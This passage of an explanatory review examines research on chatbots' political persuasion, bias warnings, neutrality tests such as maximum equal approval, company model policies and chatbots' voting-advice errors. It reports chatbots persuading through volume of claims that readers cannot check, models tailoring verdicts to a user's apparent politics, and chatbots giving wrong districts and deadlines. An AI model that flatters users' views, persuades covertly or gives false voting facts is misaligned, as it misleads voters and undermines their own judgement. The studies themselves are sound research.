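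Warned users stayed engaged. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare the transcripts and found that people who had read the strong warning argued more but were no more dismissive. They also wrote more. These results suggest that the warned users looked for flaws in what they read, perhaps because the warning had reminded them which side they were on.

The warning doesn't seem to have worked by reducing people's trust in AI in general. The strong warning reduced general trust in chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. It also had about the same effect on people who had trusted AI a lot beforehand as on those who hadn't.

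Chatbots were just as persuasive when people saw a general notice that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. Many chatbots show a similar line under the text box, and this result suggests that such lines do little to stop chatbots persuading people.

### A general warning that did work

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested another general warning and got a different result. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change people's views on political topics, including whether to allow denser housing in their neighbourhood. Some participants first read that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may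 emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no significant further effect.

The 48% depends on how the two experiments are combined. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage reduction for each topic and averaged the results. The average reduction in points was 2.06. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.42 points, so the warning removed only about a quarter of the change by this measure. This estimate is crude because the two averages weight the topics differently, but it is close to the 28% in the experiment on economic beliefs.

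One general warning may have worked where another failed because they described different problems. The one that worked was about somebody using the chatbot to manipulate the reader, while the one that failed was about errors that remain despite the developer's efforts. In Hovland's terms, a chatbot that someone has told to persuade lacks good faith, while one that makes mistakes has imperfect expertise, and people may have more reason to resist a lack of good faith. This is only a guess, since the experiments also used different topics and measures. Testing both warnings on the same conversation would be worthwhile.

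The result is also better evidence than Fisher and colleagues' that knowing about AI can protect people, because Orchinik and Rand randomly chose who received the information. But the information that helped was one specific fact about how people can use chatbots, so a course on neural networks might not have the same effect.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI, but no one has shown that it makes them more discerning. People who have just learned that chatbots can manipulate them may also resist a chatbot that is right, as many of those warned in the economics experiment seem to have done.

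### People also follow wrong fact-checks

People should find claims of fact easier to judge than claims of value, because they can look for evidence. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether people follow a chatbot's verdict even when it is wrong. In the study, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines, asked a chatbot about them and rated them again. The chatbot labelled each headline true, false or unverifiable, then explained its verdict and cited sources.

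The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale. The first number in each cell comes from people who used chatbots the researchers assigned, and the second from people who picked their own.

| Chatbot's verdict | Headline was true | Headline was false |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93, +1.09 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.78, −0.85 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. Calling a false headline true raised trust in it less than half as much as calling a true headline true. Some false headlines may have been too implausible for people to believe even with the chatbot's endorsement. People also trusted true headlines more to begin with, so that trust had further to fall.

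People rated each headline twice, and some may have changed their answer because they thought the researchers expected it. This could explain why trust rose after one verdict and fell after the other only if people took the verdict as a sign of which answer the researchers expected. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly. Their mistakes were not random, and the headlines they got wrong may have been hard for people to judge too.

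The researchers gave one chatbot left-leaning sources and instructions and the other right-leaning ones. Participants saw which news outlets each chatbot used, and most recognised its politics. Given a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Yet the chatbot's politics made little difference to whether people followed its verdicts on headlines. The main exception was that true headlines favouring a participant's political opponents gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed to be on the opponents' side.

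This is hard to reconcile with the economics experiment, where learning that ChatGPT favoured the other party clearly weakened its influence. One possible reason is that DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were defending a belief they held, while many of the headlines were probably new to people. People may welcome a verdict with three citations on an unfamiliar story, even from a chatbot that favours the other side. The warnings also stated outright that the chatbot might be biased against the participants' side, whereas people had to infer this from the list of news outlets.

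### Seeming neutral or making a case?

The bias warnings give a rough idea of how much of a chatbot's influence depends on people thinking it is fair. They removed roughly a quarter to a half of the change in opinion. The true share could be higher, because some people will have read the warning and not believed it. It could also be lower, because a warning about the opposing party gives people a reason to resist the chatbot's arguments, as well as correcting a false impression of neutrality.

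Other evidence suggests that a chatbot can persuade people who don't think it is neutral. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people who had the open conversation rated the chatbot as much more biased (by 1.28 standard deviations) than people who had chatted about autumn did, but they still moved by 21 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, so the models' advantage over debaters didn't depend on an AI label. This fits the earlier finding by Gallegos and colleagues that labelling a message as AI-written barely changes how much it persuades. Once Hackenburg's team accounted for the number of claims in each conversation, the models' advantage was no longer statistically detectable.

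So most of the influence in these experiments seems to come from what the chatbot writes, but not necessarily from the quality of its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Participants' sense of how much the chatbot had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05). A long list of claims may persuade because one of them appeals to the reader, because the reader can't answer them all, or because its length makes the case look strong, but the data don't show which.

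A chatbot's influence does not seem to depend on tailoring the argument to the reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages and interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

Moral advice may work differently, since people in the trolley experiments followed ChatGPT just as readily when it gave no reasons. Arguments may matter more when a chatbot is trying to change someone's opinion than when the person has asked it for one.

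### What the experiments leave out

In everyday use, people have to raise political topics themselves, and they rarely do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

The share of users who ask for a recommendation can be larger than the share of conversations in which they ask. If each user has ten conversations a week and one conversation in 10,000 includes a request, about one user in a thousand asks that week. Over a campaign the total would be higher, particularly if more people ask as the election approaches. In the Scottish poll described earlier, 7% of people said they had used a chatbot to help decide their vote.

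The people who do ask may also differ from those in experiments. Velez and colleagues expect them to be more interested in politics, and such people are usually harder to persuade. But someone who asks a chatbot how to vote on a rent measure may be undecided and looking for a reason to choose. Experiments that assign a topic to both kinds of people don't show which of them would have raised it on their own.

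Experiments also present the chatbot's side without opposing arguments. In a real campaign, a voter who reads an argument against rent control will soon hear one in favour from a neighbour or a leaflet. Hearing both sides probably weakens the effect of a single conversation. It may do less to weaken a slant that millions of people encounter each time they ask about a subject, especially one that nobody else is discussing. The longest study of covert persuasion lasted eight weeks and concerned one policy. No experiment has followed people for years as they get slightly slanted answers on dozens of topics.

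The effects fade, but this is less reassuring when people choose when to consult a chatbot. Someone who discusses rent control with one in January will probably have forgotten most of the conversation by a vote in November, but a tenant who asks the evening before will still feel the full effect when she votes.

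## How should a chatbot answer when people disagree?

When a tenant asks a chatbot about rent control before a vote, the company behind it has already largely decided what kind of answer she will get. The chatbot might decline to answer, present both sides without choosing, or openly take a side and give reasons. There are good arguments for each approach, but a balanced answer can also change minds. In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, even the neutral chatbot shifted people's views of policies they had never heard of.

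### Decline, balance or take a side?

The best argument for a chatbot declining to take sides is that nobody gave the company behind it a mandate to advise voters. A columnist who opposes rent caps signs her name and competes with other columnists, whereas a popular chatbot can give the same opinion to everyone who asks. Users also can't check whether its judgments about values are sound.

But a chatbot that won't discuss rent control also withholds facts about it, such as what happened to construction after the last cap. The company has to decide which topics are too political to discuss, which is itself a political choice. The chatbot may then apply the rule unevenly, as the older Claude model did with Harris and Trump.

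In 2025, OpenAI moved away from declining to answer. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the new rules as a defence of intellectual freedom, and Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a line from them: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". That seems too sweeping. Refusing to discuss a minister's scandal helps the minister, but it is hard to see whose agenda a chatbot serves by declining to tell anyone how to vote.

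Two papers reject the idea of a chatbot that informs people without ever changing their minds. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that such a chatbot would lie to keep people from changing their minds. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, add that it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's view. They write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

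A balanced answer has the advantage of letting readers weigh the arguments themselves. They can use it without sharing the company's values, and they may find an argument they wouldn't have thought of. A landlord and his tenant can use the same chatbot and at least argue from the same material. The drawbacks are that someone who wanted help with a decision is left with the hardest part of it, and that a balanced format can hide a slant.

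An openly stated view is more useful than a slanted summary to a person who wants a second opinion, and it is easier to discount. Openly partisan sources are also not new. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, almost 90% of the American city dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised their party ties. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that an openly partial mediator can sometimes help resolve a conflict.

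However, the experiment by Velez and colleagues showed that openness does little to limit a chatbot's influence. Readers also can't reliably discount a view that changes with the asker, as in the audit by Törnberg and Schimmel. And a reader in 1870 could buy the other party's paper, whereas most chatbots' default answers lean the same way.

On most contested questions, a chatbot should probably give a balanced answer by default and a verdict if asked, naming the value behind that verdict. It should balance only the part of the question that depends on values. *AI's Political Architecture* similarly argues that models should lay out the trade-offs when the evidence is mixed or values decide the matter, and give a plain answer when the evidence is overwhelming. Its author, Andrew Hall, accepts that it is enormously difficult to decide when a question is empirical and the evidence is settled.

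### What users say they want

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI. The instructions came from an earlier survey, PRISM, which asked English-speaking online workers to describe, in two to five sentences, how a language model should always behave.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to share unpopular views. If a chatbot answered a question about rent control with what most economists think, people who wanted expert opinion would be satisfied, but those who wanted unpopular views might suspect it was hiding them.

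People also often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do when asked. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that standard training can't capture this distinction, because raters only choose the better of two replies. A rater who wants balance by default and a frank verdict on request can't express both preferences in a single choice.

These figures are approximate. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and a person who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it. Two people who labelled the same answers reached an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey was also about AI in general, not politics. Hall's team found that Americans of both parties preferred political answers that seemed unslanted.

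### A test for neutrality

Users may prefer unslanted answers, but developers who want to provide them need a way to recognise them. In his 2025 post, Stray proposed a test called maximum equal approval. An answer passes if as many people as possible on each side would agree that it fairly includes their perspective, and if the same percentage of each side approves.

Stray and colleagues later turned this into a procedure. Suppose that people on both sides of an issue rate several answers to the same question. Let s1 be the first side's average approval of an answer and s2 the second side's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure has two steps:

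1. Discard every answer that another answer beats for one side without doing worse for the other. Economists call the set of remaining answers the Pareto frontier.
2. From the remaining answers, choose the one with the smallest gap between the sides, |s1 − s2|.

Here are three answers to the question of whether a city should cap rents, with invented scores:

| Answer | Supporters of caps (s1) | Opponents of caps (s2) | Gap |
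|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for caps | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B: gives the best case for each side | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| C: declines to discuss it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both sides prefer B to C, so the first step removes C. A stays because supporters like it best. The second step then selects B, whose gap is far smaller than A's. Without the first step, C would have been selected because its gap is zero, and a chatbot could pass the test by being equally unhelpful to everyone.

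In theory, exactly one answer on the frontier gets equal approval from both sides. Stray and colleagues assume that the frontier is close to an unbroken line, because answers can differ by a single word, and along that line one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. In practice, researchers test a handful of answers and may find none with equal scores. They can then choose an answer in another way, for example by comparing the ratio of the two scores or by picking the answer whose lower score is highest.

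The test puts equal approval ahead of total approval. Suppose a fourth answer, D, scores 0.80 with supporters and 0.66 with opponents. It would please supporters much more than B would and opponents only slightly less, but B would still do better on all three measures of the gap. Stray and colleagues defend this with John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society, so that they can't tailor the rules to their advantage. They also argue that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides, as a mediator must. Whether that justifies choosing B over D depends on how much a gap of 0.14 would reduce trust, which nobody has measured.

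### What happened when 7,434 Americans tried it

Stray and colleagues applied the test to 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they assigned people to sides by their answer to one survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, rather than by party. They also took ten questions per issue from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, for a total of 200 prompts.

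Each prompt got eight answers. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, all of which have successors. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each read four answers on different issues, without knowing where they came from, and rated each answer on seven statements. That produced 208,152 ratings, which the researchers released as a dataset called PARETO.

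The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement scored 0, a neutral reply 0.5, agreement 0.75 and strong agreement 1. The table shows the average score for people on the more conservative and more liberal side of each issue, and the number of issues on which each type of answer won the test.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
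| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |

The balanced answer did well with both sides. Their approval of it differed by less than 5% on average, and each side liked it only about 8% less than an answer that argued its own case. Stray and colleagues note, however, that average approval on either side rarely exceeded 0.70. A score of 0.69 falls just short of "agree".

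Every default answer except Grok's did noticeably better with the liberal side. This is probably not because liberals like AI more, since they and conservatives rated the balanced answer almost the same. The lean also varied by issue, and most default answers did better with the conservative side on school vouchers and on free-speech protection for hate speech.

Grok's default answers resemble answer C in the example. The two sides rated them about equally on average, but other answers usually pleased both sides more, and Grok's were on the frontier for only one issue in 20. The average ratings were close partly because leans on different issues cancelled out. Grok did better with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and better with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

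Results for single issues are less certain than the averages. About 186 people read each type of answer on each issue, or about 93 per side if the issue split them evenly. If we assume a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's average could be off by about 0.06 in either direction:

1.96 × 0.3 ÷ √93 ≈ 0.06

Some of the 20 winners may therefore have won by chance. The averages across all issues are based on about 20 times as many readings, so the balanced answer's overall advantage is much more reliable than its exact count of 12 wins.

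### Where balance cost more

On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer on their own side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these differences to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

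People who consider abortion to be killing, or a ban on it to be a grave injustice, can reasonably object to a neutral summary because they see it as treating the question as open. A balanced answer can treat both sides alike and still contradict one side's belief that the question is settled.

Some participants also liked frankness, including one who praised Grok's default answer on gun control for stating its view at once without "trying to sugar-coat it". But balanced answers attracted the least hostility. Their average score across the seven statements was 0.25 or less in only 4% of readings, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones, many of whose readers were on the opposite side.

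The strangest result is that people considered an argument for their own side at least as fair as an answer that gave both. Their agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2% lower for the balanced answer. This fits the earlier finding that a chatbot which agrees with its user can seem objective, and it shows why a developer can't measure neutrality by asking users in general whether answers seem fair. The test by Stray and colleagues addresses this by asking each side separately and comparing the results.

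All the models also got lower approval when questions were worded in a politically charged way than when they were worded neutrally. Tests that use only neutrally worded questions may therefore overstate how satisfied people are with answers to their own questions.

### Would people choose the balanced chatbot?

Stray and colleagues suggest that a loss of less than 10% may be small enough for balanced models to satisfy partisan users. Approval was correlated with trust and willingness to use the model again, but participants read one answer to a stranger's question and had no rival chatbot to switch to. Even a small difference in satisfaction could matter over hundreds of conversations.

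Maximum equal approval picks the best single answer to give everyone. But a chatbot that guessed each user's politics could give conservatives the conservative answer and liberals the liberal one, and would score about 0.75 with both, compared with 0.69 for balance. This weakens the commercial case for the test, because a company that cared only about approval would do better by tailoring its answers.

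Stray and colleagues give a different argument against tailoring. They write that one source everyone trusts is better than several sources when hostile groups each trust their own. They accept that there is a place for AI built for advocacy, but argue that the public also needs some widely used models that both sides trust.

### Approval is not truth

The most obvious objection to this test is that people may approve of a false answer or dislike a true one. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues limited their study to policy questions that depend on values. They also expect the test to push models towards accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They cite evidence that partisan motives can help crowds of volunteers check facts, but they haven't tested whether the same happens with their test.

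There is some reason for doubt, since participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Each participant faced only one persuader, and an opponent who knows the subject might be better at spotting false claims, though neither side will object to a false claim that both believe.

The test could also reward a chatbot for leaving out a true fact. Answer B scored 0.70 with supporters of caps and 0.68 with opponents. If adding a sound study showing that caps reduce construction changed those scores to 0.60 and 0.72, both versions would stay on the frontier, because each would score higher than the other with one side. But the gap between the two sides would grow from 0.02 to 0.12, so the version without the study would win.

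Stray and colleagues reply that facts and values are hard to separate in real controversies, and that many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to believe. Both points seem true, and they make the problem harder to avoid because few political questions are then purely about values. A developer could first reject any answer that omits an important and well-supported fact, then use approval to choose among the rest. Somebody would still have to decide which facts are important, since that can't be determined by testing for approval.

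### Who counts as a side?

Most political questions have more than two answers. A city might cap all rents, cap only those in old buildings, pay tenants a subsidy, build public housing or do nothing. A chatbot's answer would be unreadable if it included every position. Wikipedia's editors face the same problem when they decide which views to exclude as fringe, but a chatbot has to respond to whatever people type rather than cover a fixed set of articles.

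Stray and colleagues suggest that a chatbot choose which views to include by how many people hold them, not by how good the ideas are. If an answer has room for k positions and the population is n people, any like-minded group of at least n/k people should find its view represented. With room for four positions in a city of a million, a group of 250,000 who want public housing would be guaranteed a place, but a proposal with 5,000 supporters would have no such guarantee, however good the arguments for it.

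A chatbot could give each view space in proportion to how many people hold it. This rule is easy to defend on questions of value, where no one has special authority, but it works badly for claims of fact. If a quarter of a population believed that a vaccine causes a disease it doesn't cause, the chatbot would give that belief a quarter of its answer, and some readers would infer from its inclusion that experts are divided.

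From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that critics blamed it for leading networks to avoid contentious subjects so they wouldn't owe airtime to anyone who wanted it. The essay adds that neutrality in general risks giving unpopular or fringe views as much time as better-supported ones. Like those networks, a chatbot developer who had to satisfy every side might find it simplest to have the model say less.

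Stray and colleagues argue that once enough people believe a dangerous idea for there to be a recognisable controversy, the idea is no longer fringe, and suppressing it would probably do harm. They argue that a faction excluded from the democratic process is likely to attack democracy itself. They make exceptions, such as incitement to violence. Their argument is more convincing for policies than for factual errors. People who want to end immigration can reasonably expect a chatbot to present their case well, but giving people the correct number of immigrants helps them more than defending a mistaken estimate.

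Another objection is that treating two sides equally isn't fair if one has more power. Landlords, for example, may already have lobbyists and newspapers to make their case. Stray and colleagues respond that equal approval often helps the weaker side, because a group with 10% of the population counts for as much as one with 90%. They add that the sides often disagree about which is more powerful. The first reply applies to small minorities, but not to tenants in a city where most people rent.

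### Covering every view, or getting as close as possible

Overton pluralism is an alternative standard that doesn't require equal approval. It is named after the Overton window, the range of positions that people in a society treat as acceptable to argue for. Stray and colleagues describe a measure of it that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested with 1,208 participants. The measure scores an answer by the share of perspectives in the window that the answer includes. If the five rent policies above were the whole window, an answer that covered two of them would score 40%.

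Adding perspectives to an answer can only raise its coverage score. Stray and colleagues consider this a weakness, because longer answers are harder to read and including one group's view may lower another group's approval. The second reason is less persuasive. Conservatives marked down the balanced answer on abortion for including the other side, and a coverage score would not have counted their displeasure, which seems right if the aim is to inform them. Coverage is probably the better standard for someone who wants to learn the options, and approval is probably better for someone choosing a chatbot that both sides of a divided town could use.

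*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, and both standards fit that view. Maximum equal approval identifies the best answer only among those researchers tested, and only for the sides they defined. The study tested eight types of answer, and someone could well write a ninth that both sides prefer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

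*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's current Model Spec, from October 2026, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

Whether a user can change a default depends on the level of the rule. A Japanese comparison of the August and October versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), lists five levels. No instruction in a conversation can override the top level, and only OpenAI can set the second. Developers can change rules at the third level, and users can switch off those at the fourth with an explicit instruction. Rules at the fifth stop applying when the context makes it clear that they don't fit. OpenAI wants as many rules as possible at this level, to give users freedom and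 avoid paternalism.

The Spec also says the model should support people's own judgement. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. 日本時事新聞 also reports a rule against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. These two aims conflict when a tenant types "just tell me how to vote", because a list of considerations may feel like a lecture to her, while a verdict does part of her thinking for her.

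Allowing a chatbot to take a side still leaves open which side it should take. A model that gives a conservative verdict to a user it can identify as conservative, as models in the audit by Törnberg and Schimmel often did, may be telling her what she wants to hear.

Anthropic makes balance Claude's default on political questions and tests for what it calls even-handedness. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 covered even-handedness, the rate of refusals and the ability to offer opposing perspectives. If refusals weren't counted, a model that refused both sides equally often would look perfectly fair, a problem that the first step of maximum equal approval also prevents.

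OpenAI has its own test, which distinguishes five kinds of bias. Both companies run a set of political prompts through their models and have an AI model grade the answers. This method is cheap and easy to repeat, but Hall (a paid adviser to Meta, a competitor, on unrelated matters) objects that a model may not detect biases it shares. In his team's research, language models' grades often differed from how Americans perceived the same answers. He also doubts that the public will trust companies to evaluate their own models.

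Stray and colleagues add that the companies' tests cover only the American left-right divide and don't involve human readers. In their own data, people's positions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with that divide, so a model could balance liberals against conservatives and still favour one side of those issues. They also call the tests proprietary and opaque, which seems too harsh on Anthropic, since it published its test for others to use.

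### The US order on federal purchases

In July 2025 the White House issued an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Stray and colleagues summarise as requiring "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. They write that AI companies have responded by adjusting their models to do well on tests of neutrality. If companies make the same adjustments to the models they sell to everyone, the order may also affect the answers that ordinary users get.

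Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet offered guidance on defining or measuring ideological bias, or on avoiding a slide into government censorship. Without a definition, an official could call almost any answer biased, and a cautious contractor might prefer a model that hedges or declines to answer. The order's title also names only one direction of bias, while a test such as maximum equal approval would penalise a lean to the right as heavily as a lean to the left.

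An agency that adopted such a test could ask contractors for survey results from both sides of each issue, which would be harder to dispute than one official's impression. The agency would still have to choose the issues, the sides and the people to survey, and an administration could use those choices to influence the result without telling a company what its chatbot should write.

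## What does consulting chatbots do to public debate?

Critics fear that chatbots will misinform voters, steer them towards particular parties, make them worse at talking to one another and leave everyone thinking alike. Supporters hope for the reverse, since a chatbot will explain a ballot measure at any hour to someone who would never read a manifesto. Researchers have run randomised experiments on how chatbots affect knowledge and conversation. Regulators, academics and journalists have counted the errors in chatbots' voting advice, but they have not measured how many votes those errors changed. The evidence on whether chatbots make opinion more uniform is mostly indirect.

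### Do chatbots leave voters less informed?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research political issues before the election. Of those who had, 87% rated the answers accurate, but users' ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

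The institute therefore also ran a trial with 1,147 UK residents. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated the statements again. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by almost the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

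The trial's best estimate is that chatbots taught people as effectively as search, but it can't rule out a moderate difference. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Relative to the effect of 0.26, that interval means chatbots could have taught people anywhere from about a third less than search to about half more. Luettgau and colleagues note that the interval covers the whole range of differences they had defined in advance as negligible, but the usual test for equivalence requires the negligible range to cover the whole interval.

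In another trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed what people learned. This is consistent with the experiments in which chatbots changed opinions, because a chatbot can persuade someone to stop supporting rent control using only true facts.

Researching the four issues also moved people towards progressive views, but it did so as much with search engines as with chatbots. So when a person's views shift to the left after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot's lean may not be the cause.

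The models in these trials are old, and most chatbots can now search the web. Many search engines now show AI summaries, which blurs the comparison between chatbots and search engines. The participants also had time set aside to research national issues that the press covers heavily. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That seems fair for issues like immigration, but voters may fare much worse with local questions, such as who is running for the school board.

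Chatbots also do reasonably well against deliberate falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield, an expert NPR interviewed, thought a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did that well with a traditional search engine. A failure rate of one in four is less alarming when compared with how people would do without the chatbot.

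### Chatbots as voting advisers

Many Dutch voters use StemWijzer or Kieskompas, websites that compare a person's answers on a list of policies with the parties' positions. Shortly before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority tested several chatbots against these tools. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), an article from a consortium of Dutch universities, reports that the chatbots' top match was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Parties such as the CDA and BBB hardly appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

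This bias differs from a lean to the left or right. The two favoured parties are on opposite sides, so the chatbots might look balanced if researchers averaged their recommendations on a left-right scale. One possible explanation is that a chatbot works out which side a voter is on and names the best-known party there. The centrist party D66, which the chatbots seldom recommended, went on to win the most votes.

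The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a Danish study in which researchers created fictional voters from real candidates' questionnaire answers and asked several models which party each voter should choose. The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put Venstre, the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats first.

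When the same team had the models answer political questions, all of them landed at or left of the centre. That lean can't explain why they recommend Liberal Alliance so often and Venstre so rarely, since both parties are on the right. The models relied only on what they had learned in training, which was mostly in English, so a chatbot that looked up the parties' programmes might do better.

Matching voters to parties is one of the few kinds of political advice that anyone can check, because parties publish their positions. A chatbot's poor performance at this task is harder to excuse than a debatable opinion on a policy.

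Judging by press interviews, voters in the US midterms of November 2026 mostly asked chatbots to match candidates to their values. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), which first appeared in the New York Times, describes a Los Angeles Democrat who sent Claude a photo of her ballot for a local election and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and suggest strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginian spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. A rule against recommending candidates therefore has little effect once users supply their own values.

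### How often were the facts wrong?

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post test, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) misreports the result as "a nearly 48-percent error rate". The chatbots failed to name any congressional district for an address 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. So about 11% of the guides (0.52 × 22%) had the wrong district, and about 41% had the right one. A guide without a district is not much use, but it is less harmful than one that sends a voter to research the wrong candidates.

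Other tests found very different error rates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven AI tools. In the study, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the report. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI had found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.

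Some of the gap may come from counting answers and not claims. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is then:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

A chatbot can get 98% of its claims right and still make a mistake in a third of its answers. The harm depends on which claim is wrong. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, while a misstated vote share from 2018 does little harm.

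The effect of consulting a chatbot also depends on what the voter would have done otherwise. The Inquirer article quotes a Baltimore voter who spent about 20 hours researching the previous election and one hour on this one, with a chatbot's help. He probably learned less than he would have by spending 20 hours again. But a Californian choosing among 61 candidates for governor said that using Claude led to "the most informed voting that I have ever done". Yamil Velez, who led the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, points out in the same article that most voters won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. He says that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that chatbots are becoming more accurate.

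Chatbots may also change what others publish. Velez thinks chatbots favour candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media, because those candidates' views are easier to find. The Inquirer article reports that campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points. Schaul and Duncan traced many of the errors in the voter guides to websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. If such sites become more common, a voter who checks a chatbot's answer online may find the same mistake and take it as confirmation.

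### Do people talk to each other differently afterwards?

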